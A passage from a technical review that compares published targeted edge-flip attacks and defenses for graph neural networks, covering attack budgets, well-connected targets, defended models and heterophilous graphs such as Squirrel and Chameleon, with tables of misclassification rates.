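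L1D-RND's rank varies the most across victim models. It is far behind against the GCN, but it is the strongest single-flip attack against PNA, as it was on Citeseer and Pubmed. With two flips, it also beats FGA against every victim except the GCN. One possible reason is that other models give more weight than a GCN does to the hubs that L1D-RND favors.

More flips help the optimized attacks more than they help the baseline. With five flips against the GCN, Nettack reached 63.7 percent and L1D-RND 32.1, so optimization roughly doubled the damage. Testing only one flip against PNA would make optimization look worthless.

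Zheng and colleagues reported that the ranking of methods hardly changed with the budget, so they considered it reasonable to fix one budget for their leaderboard. The 2026 results show that a single budget isn't enough for targeted attacks. The two findings don't contradict each other, because Zheng and colleagues used different attacks and measured accuracy over many nodes.

Counting wins can also exaggerate small differences. On Pubmed, with one flip against the GCN, GOttack counts as the winner with 35.9 percent, although FGA reached 35.6. Running times on Pubmed differed far more. For 50 targets with one flip each, FGA took 14 seconds, SGA 18, GOttack 154, PR-BCD 174 and Nettack 424, while PGD took more than an hour.

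### Three attacks on OGB-arXiv

Ngo and colleagues allowed 120 hours for each tuning process or attack on a single split. On OGB-arXiv, they could fully evaluate only SGA, PR-BCD and L1D-RND within the time and memory limits, and only against a GCN and GraphSAGE. The table gives the misclassification rates for these attacks, in percent, with fixed weights.

| Victim | Attack | 1 flip | 2 flips | 3 flips | 4 flips | 5 flips |
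| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GCN | SGA | 36.7 | 48.7 | 56.0 | 57.3 | 58.7 |
| GCN | PR-BCD | 23.3 | 34.0 | 38.0 | 40.7 | 39.3 |
| GCN | L1D-RND | 16.0 | 30.7 | 36.0 | 38.0 | 36.7 |
| GraphSAGE | SGA | 40.7 | 56.0 | 63.3 | 72.0 | 71.3 |
| GraphSAGE | PR-BCD | 20.7 | 24.7 | 22.0 | 24.7 | 28.0 |
| GraphSAGE | L1D-RND | 16.7 | 27.3 | 33.3 | 29.3 | 34.7 |

SGA did best at every budget, and also after retraining. With two or more flips, PR-BCD was barely better than L1D-RND against the GCN and worse against GraphSAGE. Each rate comes from 150 attacks over three runs on one split, so differences of a few points mean little, but SGA's lead is much larger than that.

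This ranking reverses the one Geisler and colleagues found on the same graph, where PR-BCD succeeded far more often than SGA against a GCN. In their experiment, PR-BCD could use the victim's own weights, whereas in the 2026 benchmark it had to use a surrogate model. The targets and budgets also differed, but the attacker's knowledge is the most likely reason for such a large reversal. PR-BCD appears to be very effective when the attacker has the victim's weights, but much less so when the attacker doesn't know the model.

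### Do many links protect a node?

Ngo and colleagues report that nodes with many links are hard to attack. After retraining, the undefended models misclassified only 5 to 28 percent of the best-connected targets, depending on the attack. These rates are averages over the models and the three homophilous graphs. In the 2018 test by Zügner and colleagues, however, Nettack fooled a GCN on 95 percent of the targets with more than 100 links.

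The two tests used different budgets. In the 2018 test, the attacker could make two more changes than the target node had links. Zügner and colleagues chose this rule because well-connected nodes are harder to attack. In the 2026 test, the attacker could make at most five changes for any target.

| Target's links | 2018 budget | 2018 budget per link | Largest 2026 budget | 2026 budget per link |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
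| 2 | 4 | 2.00 | 5 | 2.50 |
| 10 | 12 | 1.20 | 5 | 0.50 |
| 30 | 32 | 1.07 | 5 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 102 | 1.02 | 5 | 0.05 |

The 2018 and 2026 budgets are nearly the same for a target with two links. For a target with 100 links, the 2018 attacker could add more than 100 false neighbors, while the 2026 attacker could change only five links.

Both results can be right, because well-connected nodes resist a fixed number of link changes but lose most of that protection when the attacker's budget grows with their number of links. Chen, Wu and colleagues tested a budget between these two extremes, and their result fits this explanation. With 20 link changes per target, they fooled a GCN on fewer than half of the best-connected nodes of Polblogs.

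The budget may not explain the whole gap. Nettack could also change node features in 2018, the graph used for the breakdown by number of links isn't named, and the groups of well-connected nodes differed. To isolate the budget's effect, both budget rules would have to be tested on the same targets, using only edge flips.

The decline within the 2026 results is gradual. The next table averages the misclassification rates of Nettack, FGA and PR-BCD over the four undefended models with fixed weights.

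| Target's links | Cora (%) | Citeseer (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 88 | 84 |
| 3 | 79 | 71 |
| 5 | 61 | 47 |
| 7 | 50 | 31 |
| 10 | 31 | 35 |
| 14 | 6 | 0 |

The rates don't fall at every step. Cora targets with 12 links had a rate of 47 percent, but the standard deviation was 41 points, so this exception may be due to chance. The breakdown also omits the attacker's budget, which limits its use, because the rate for a node with seven links depends heavily on whether the attacker had one flip or five.

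Ngo and colleagues argue that earlier studies overstated the power of attacks by neglecting well-connected targets. In their tests, choosing some targets by their number of links lowered misclassification rates by 9.8 points on average, and by 15 points on Pubmed. This is good evidence that the choice of targets matters when the budget is fixed. The criticism applies less to the 2018 study, which reported results for well-connected nodes and found them vulnerable under its own budget rule.

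The better rule depends on what limits the attacker. A fixed budget suits a fraudster who pays for every fake connection, for whom a customer with 100 genuine connections is an expensive target. If the main constraint is that the change shouldn't look large beside the target's existing links, a budget that grows with the number of those links makes more sense, although that number plus two is a very loose limit for this purpose.

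### Low error rates for defended models

GNNGuard, which removes or downweights edges between dissimilar nodes, did best by a wide margin among the defended models on the homophilous graphs. With one flip, its average misclassification rate over the seven attacks was 5.01 percent for evasion and 5.92 percent for poisoning. The table shows the average of the two settings, in percent, along with the average for the four undefended models.

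| Model | 1 flip | 5 flips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Undefended | 27.8 | 52.2 |
| RGCN | 28.8 | 55.6 |
| Jaccard-GCN | 24.8 | 50.9 |
| ElasticGNN | 23.4 | 43.9 |
| GCORN | 21.1 | 34.9 |
| GRAND | 20.3 | 40.9 |
| GARNET | 18.9 | 45.2 |
| RUNG | 18.8 | 33.2 |
| GNNGuard | 5.5 | 17.6 |

ElasticGNN tolerates large differences between some linked nodes, GCORN constrains the model's weight matrices, and GARNET rebuilds the graph from its strongest patterns. GCORN and RUNG exceeded the available resources on Pubmed, so their averages cover only Cora and Citeseer. RGCN was no better than the undefended models, and Jaccard-GCN was only slightly better.

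L1D-RND did surprisingly well against defenses. Across three defended models, three graphs and five budgets, it was the strongest attack in 19 of 45 evasion settings and 18 of 45 poisoning settings. Its success depended heavily on the defense. It was the strongest attack in 26 of 30 settings against GRAND but came last in every setting against Jaccard-GCN. Nettack still had the best average rank over eight defenses.

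Ngo and colleagues doubt, because of these wins, how much the more elaborate attacks have achieved. The wins are also a reason to doubt the defenses' scores. If a rule that never uses a model can do more damage than an optimized attack, the optimized attack can't have come close to the worst case for that defense. This isn't surprising, since most of the attacks optimized their flips on an undefended surrogate.

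The study assumes that neither side knows the other's method and excludes attacks designed to get around a particular defense, so it doesn't measure the worst case. Ngo and colleagues did run PR-BCD directly on defended models and report only marginal differences from the version with a surrogate. But PR-BCD is a general method, and the 2022 study of adaptive attacks had to redesign its attacks for individual defenses. GNNGuard's 5 percent rate therefore applies to attackers who don't know it is in use, and might be much higher against those who do.

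The misclassification rate also doesn't show how much a defense reduces accuracy. It counts only targets that the defended model classified correctly before the attack, so a model can have a low rate and poor accuracy. In the extreme case, a defense that deletes every edge has a misclassification rate of zero under any edge attack, because the predictions no longer depend on the edges. GNNGuard deleted every edge in one of the heterophilous graphs.

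### What a comparable result must state

For a reader to set one attack result beside another, both need to give:

- the version of the graph, with its nodes, edges and type of features
- the share of labeled nodes, the number of random splits and how the experimenters tuned the victim
- how they chose the targets, how many links those targets had and how many the victim got wrong without an attack, including after retraining if the attack is poisoning
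- the number of flips, whether it grows with the target's links and whether feature changes count toward it
- whether the victim trained before or after the attack
- what the attacker knew about the victim and its defense, and which surrogate supplied the flips
- the spread between runs, and the result of a simple baseline with the same budget

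## Graphs in which neighbors usually differ

Most of the evidence that attackers do best by linking dissimilar nodes comes from homophilous citation networks. Liu and colleagues' voting argument also assumes that most of the target's neighbors share its class. In networks where most links already join nodes of different classes, one more such link may do no harm.

In a trading network where every link joins a buyer to a seller, the homophily ratio h is 0. If each buyer has the feature value +1 and each seller −1, a buyer with four neighbors has an average, including its own value, of (1 − 4)/5 = −0.6, and a seller with four neighbors has +0.6. A model with a single weight can separate the two classes perfectly if that weight is negative. Linking the buyer to a fifth seller moves its average to −0.67, which makes the buyer easier to classify correctly. Linking it to another buyer instead moves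 the average to −0.33, and three such links bring it to zero. The harmful edges here join nodes with the same class and features.

### When same-class links do harm

*How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2021) works out which flips are harmful at each level of homophily. In its simplified graph, all nodes of a class have the same features, and a share h of each node's neighbors belong to its own class, with the rest spread evenly over the other classes. The model averages twice, has no nonlinearity and fits the training labels exactly. The attacker makes one flip after training.

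The threshold is h = 1/C, where C is the number of classes, which is the value random linking would produce if the classes were equally large. When h is at least 1/C, a flip can harm the target only if it lowers homophily, either by adding a link between classes or by deleting one within a class. Flips at the target's own links also do more harm than flips further away.

A graph can be above this threshold even if most of its links join different classes. Squirrel and Chameleon, the two graphs of Wikipedia pages, have five classes and ratios of 0.22 and 0.23, just above 1/5. If these graphs met the other assumptions, adding links would still be harmful only when the links joined different classes.

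Below 1/C, the answer depends on how many links the two nodes have. Suppose every node in the trading network has four links and the model averages twice. After the first round, buyers score −0.6 and sellers score +0.6. After the second, a buyer scores (−0.6 + 4 × 0.6)/5 = 0.36, which is positive because the nodes two links away are other buyers. The table shows the buyer's score after one added link.

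| New neighbor | Its links before the attack | Buyer's score afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buyer | 4 | 0.29 |
| Seller | 4 | 0.40 |
| Buyer | 1 | 0.40 |
| Seller | 1 | 0.34 |

A seller with four links is linked mostly to buyers, so it passes on an average that supports the right answer. A seller with one link passes on an average too weak to offset its own value. The harmful partner is therefore a buyer if it has many links and a seller if it has few.

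The theorem gives the general condition. For a target with d links and a correctly classified new neighbor with dₐ links, a same-class link can do harm only if d > C − 2 and

dₐ ≥ (d + 2)(C − 1) / (d − C + 2),

and h must also be below

[dₐ(d − C + 2) − (d + 2)(C − 1)] / [(d + 1) C dₐ].

In the trading network, the first formula gives 1.5, so the new neighbor needs at least two links to do harm. With more classes, the condition is much harder to meet. In a graph with five classes and h = 0.134, no same-class link can harm a target with 11 links or fewer, and a target with 20 links can be harmed only by a new same-class neighbor with at least 31. Same-class links can therefore do harm only under strong heterophily and between well-connected nodes.

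### One flip on five graphs

Zhu and colleagues tested these predictions by letting Nettack flip one edge per target in three citation networks and two graphs with lower homophily. FB100, a Facebook network with two classes, has h = 0.531, which is close to random linking. Snap, a sample of a patent network with five classes, has h = 0.134. The table covers flips that raised the attack's loss on targets the surrogate had classified correctly.

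| Graph | Flips | Additions (%) | Flips that lowered homophily, true labels (%) | Flips that lowered homophily, predicted labels (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cora | 150 | 99.3 | 100 | 100 |
| Pubmed | 153 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Citeseer | 121 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| FB100 | 112 | 100 | 50.0 | 100 |
| Snap | 51 | 100 | 64.7 | 100 |

On FB100, half of the added links joined nodes with the same true class. In every such case, the GCN had classified the new neighbor differently from the target.

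These results don't test the reversal. Almost all the new neighbors on FB100 and Snap had one or two links, and none had more than five, so the theorem predicts the same direction as on a citation network. The experiments therefore don't test whether an attacker can benefit from same-class links between well-connected nodes in a real graph.

### Keeping a node's own features separate

A GCN mixes a node's features with its neighbors' features before applying any weights. This is a handicap in the trading network because a buyer's +1 partly cancels its neighbors' −1. A buyer whose only neighbor is a seller averages zero after the first round, so the model can't classify it.

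GraphSAGE instead places the node's own vector beside its neighbors' average and learns separate weights for the two. It could learn to subtract the neighbors' average from the node's own value, which gives a buyer linked only to sellers a score of 1 − (−1) = 2, however many sellers there are. An attacker can't change the node's own value by changing links, only the neighbors' average. If the attacker links a buyer that has four sellers as neighbors to three other buyers, this score falls to 1.14, whereas the plain average falls to zero.

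Zhu and colleagues prove part of this, namely that when h is above 1/C, giving the node's own vector a larger share of the average reduces the damage from a harmful flip. Their derivation also implies that a larger share increases the damage for well-connected nodes under strong heterophily, because the node's own vector and its neighbors' vectors still share the same weights. In the first trading example, raising the buyer's own share from 0.2 to 0.4 moves its average from −0.6 to −0.2, and connecting it to one other buyer then makes the average positive. Strongly heterophilous graphs therefore need separate weights for the node and its neighbors.

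To measure the benefit, they attacked 180 randomly chosen targets per graph with Nettack, allowing as many flips as each target had links, and retrained the models. The table gives the percentage of targets classified correctly before and after the attack. GraphSAGE, GPR-GNN, CPGNN and APPNP keep a node's own features separate in some way. CPGNN also learns which classes tend to link to each other, and APPNP predicts from features first and keeps mixing that prediction back in as it averages. SVD is the filter that keeps only the strongest patterns in the graph.

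| Model | Cora, before | Cora, after | FB100, before | FB100, after | Snap, before | Snap, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GCN | 82.8 | 18.3 | 56.1 | 0.0 | 30.6 | 2.2 |
| GraphSAGE | 82.2 | 36.7 | 60.0 | 33.9 | 24.4 | 16.7 |
| GPR-GNN | 82.2 | 21.7 | 56.7 | 2.8 | 27.8 | 4.4 |
| CPGNN | 81.7 | 47.2 | 66.1 | 49.4 | 28.9 | 21.7 |
| APPNP | 72.2 | 58.3 | 58.9 | 36.7 | 28.3 | 25.0 |
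| GNNGuard | 77.2 | 58.3 | 67.2 | 0.6 | 28.3 | 9.4 |
| GCN with SVD | 75.6 | 53.3 | 50.6 | 41.7 | 27.8 | 25.0 |
| GraphSAGE with SVD | 77.2 | 71.7 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 27.2 | 26.7 |
| No links | 64.4 | 64.4 | 57.8 | 57.8 | 30.0 | 30.0 |

Under attack, GraphSAGE still classified 34 percent of its FB100 targets correctly, while the GCN classified none correctly and CPGNN did better than both. GPR-GNN gained almost no robustness, so separation alone isn't enough. GNNGuard was the most accurate model on FB100 before the attack and nearly the worst after it. Its filter keeps links between nodes with similar features, but feature similarity may be a poor indicator of class in that network.

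The last row of the table shows a network that doesn't use the links. On Snap, the links barely help any model even before the attack, so a defender would lose almost nothing by ignoring them. On FB100, only GraphSAGE with SVD beats the network without links after the attack, by four targets out of 180. The clearest benefit is on Cora, a homophilous graph. But none of these attacks was adaptive, and SVD filtering failed on a similar citation network when Mujkanovic and colleagues designed an attack for it.

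Metattack had similar results on Cora. After it changed 20 percent of the edges, the GCN's test accuracy fell from 83.1 to 32.0 percent, GraphSAGE's from 82.2 to 54.7 and CPGNN's from 80.7 to 74.6. On FB100 and Snap, it lowered the GCN's accuracy by only about two points, so there was little damage to prevent.

Zhu and colleagues also computed certificates, using a method that classifies many randomly altered copies of the graph and takes a majority vote. On Snap, the average certificate for a correctly classified node covered 0.06 added links for the GCN, 0.19 for GraphSAGE and 1.68 for APPNP. These figures don't depend on any particular attack. But a model that ignored links would get the best possible certificates, and APPNP is no more accurate than such a model on Snap.

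### Squirrel and Chameleon

Ngo and colleagues included Squirrel and Chameleon in their benchmark of targeted attacks. The table gives the percentage of initially correct targets that a GCN misclassified after one flip, with the standard deviation across runs.

| Attack | Squirrel, evasion | Squirrel, poisoning | Chameleon, evasion | Chameleon, poisoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PR-BCD | 69.87 ± 10.76 | 70.27 ± 11.16 | 58.00 ± 18.53 | 64.80 ± 14.69 |
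| FGA | 62.40 ± 14.64 | 63.87 ± 12.25 | 62.40 ± 7.72 | 66.40 ± 8.25 |
| SGA | 52.00 ± 6.19 | 53.47 ± 5.97 | 45.47 ± 10.38 | 51.47 ± 9.12 |
| PGD | 47.73 ± 10.25 | 52.27 ± 8.21 | 44.00 ± 20.95 | 53.47 ± 17.98 |
| L1D-RND | 24.93 ± 33.09 | 34.67 ± 27.36 | 21.87 ± 28.89 | 35.60 ± 22.31 |
| GOttack | 13.33 ± 4.64 | 13.60 ± 3.79 | 23.47 ± 8.16 | 27.07 ± 8.48 |
| Nettack | 1.87 ± 3.34 | 2.80 ± 2.24 | 3.07 ± 2.60 | 7.87 ± 4.98 |

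Nettack, the best attack on the homophilous graphs, almost never succeeds here, while PR-BCD makes the GCN misclassify more than two-thirds of the Squirrel targets. PR-BCD's success is surprising for a single flip, since Squirrel nodes have roughly 80 links on average. One possible reason is that the tuning could choose a GCN that sums the vectors of a node's neighbors or takes their maximum, instead of averaging them, so a single hub could have a large effect. This would fit the weak results of Nettack and GOttack, which tend to pick peripheral nodes, but Ngo and colleagues didn't test it.

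The hub-seeking baseline, L1D-RND, varied widely between runs. On Squirrel, its rate had a mean of 24.93 percent and a standard deviation of 33.09, so at least one run must have exceeded 60 percent, and the mean does not represent a typical run. The spreads of PR-BCD and FGA overlap, so their order on either graph is uncertain.

On the heterophilous graphs, the misclassification rate averaged over all seven attacks and the undefended models was 33.96 percent after one flip and 46.86 percent after five. The corresponding rates on the homophilous graphs were 27.78 and 52.21 percent. Ngo and colleagues conclude that the first flip matters more under heterophily and later flips matter less. The comparison is shaky because their list of training runs includes no PNA model on either heterophilous graph and no GIN on Squirrel, so the averages cover different models. The graphs also differ in their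 number of links. The benchmark doesn't report which classes each flip joined, so it is unclear whether the harmful links on the heterophilous graphs ran between classes or within them.

In *A Critical Look at the Evaluation of GNNs under Heterophily*, Platonov, Kuznedelev and colleagues (2023) found that both graphs contain many duplicate nodes with the same neighbors and the same label. Some duplicates fall in the training set and others in the test set, so a model has effectively already seen some of the test nodes. The benchmark's graphs have the original 5,201 and 2,277 nodes, so they presumably include the duplicates, and nobody knows how the attack results would change without them.

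### Defenses with nothing left to attack

The next table averages the one-flip misclassification rates over the seven attacks. NoisyGNN is a defense that adds random noise during training.

| Model | Squirrel, evasion (%) | Squirrel, poisoning (%) | Chameleon, evasion (%) | Chameleon, poisoning (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GCN, undefended | 38.9 | 41.6 | 36.9 | 43.8 |
| NoisyGNN | 57.4 | 61.8 | 45.9 | 49.8 |
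| RGCN | 26.3 | 33.7 | 25.0 | 31.6 |
| GNNGuard | 31.4 | 31.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GRAND | 4.4 | 9.5 | 2.3 | 4.8 |
| RUNG | 1.7 | 13.6 | 1.3 | 12.3 |

GNNGuard's misclassification rate of zero on Chameleon doesn't show useful robustness, because the model deleted every edge and classified each page by its features alone. This discards any useful information in the links, and the misclassification rate doesn't measure that loss. In the 2020 comparison by Zhu, Heimann and colleagues, a GCN was about 13 points more accurate on this graph than a network that didn't use links. The rate may also rise if an attacker knows how the filter works, since a link added between the target and a page with similar features could survive the filter and give the target its only neighbor.

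On Squirrel, GNNGuard failed on 31.4 percent of targets, compared with 4 to 8 percent on the citation networks. The rates for evasion and poisoning are identical to two decimal places, which is odd if the model was retrained and may be a reporting error. Ngo and colleagues say that Jaccard-GCN also collapses under heterophily, but they could not run it on these graphs because of an implementation error.

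RUNG's rates are harder to interpret. It ignores neighbors whose representations are too different, so on these graphs it may ignore most links, much as GNNGuard does on Chameleon. Ngo and colleagues call it the best defense in one passage and cite the same low rates as a sign of instability in another. Its accuracy before the attack would help determine which interpretation is right.

Retraining raised RUNG's rate on Squirrel by 12 points but hardly changed it on Cora and Citeseer. One flip among more than 200,000 edges is unlikely to have changed the learned weights that much. Even Nettack's rate rose, from 0.27 to 6.53 percent. Many of these errors may come from retraining itself rather than from the attack.
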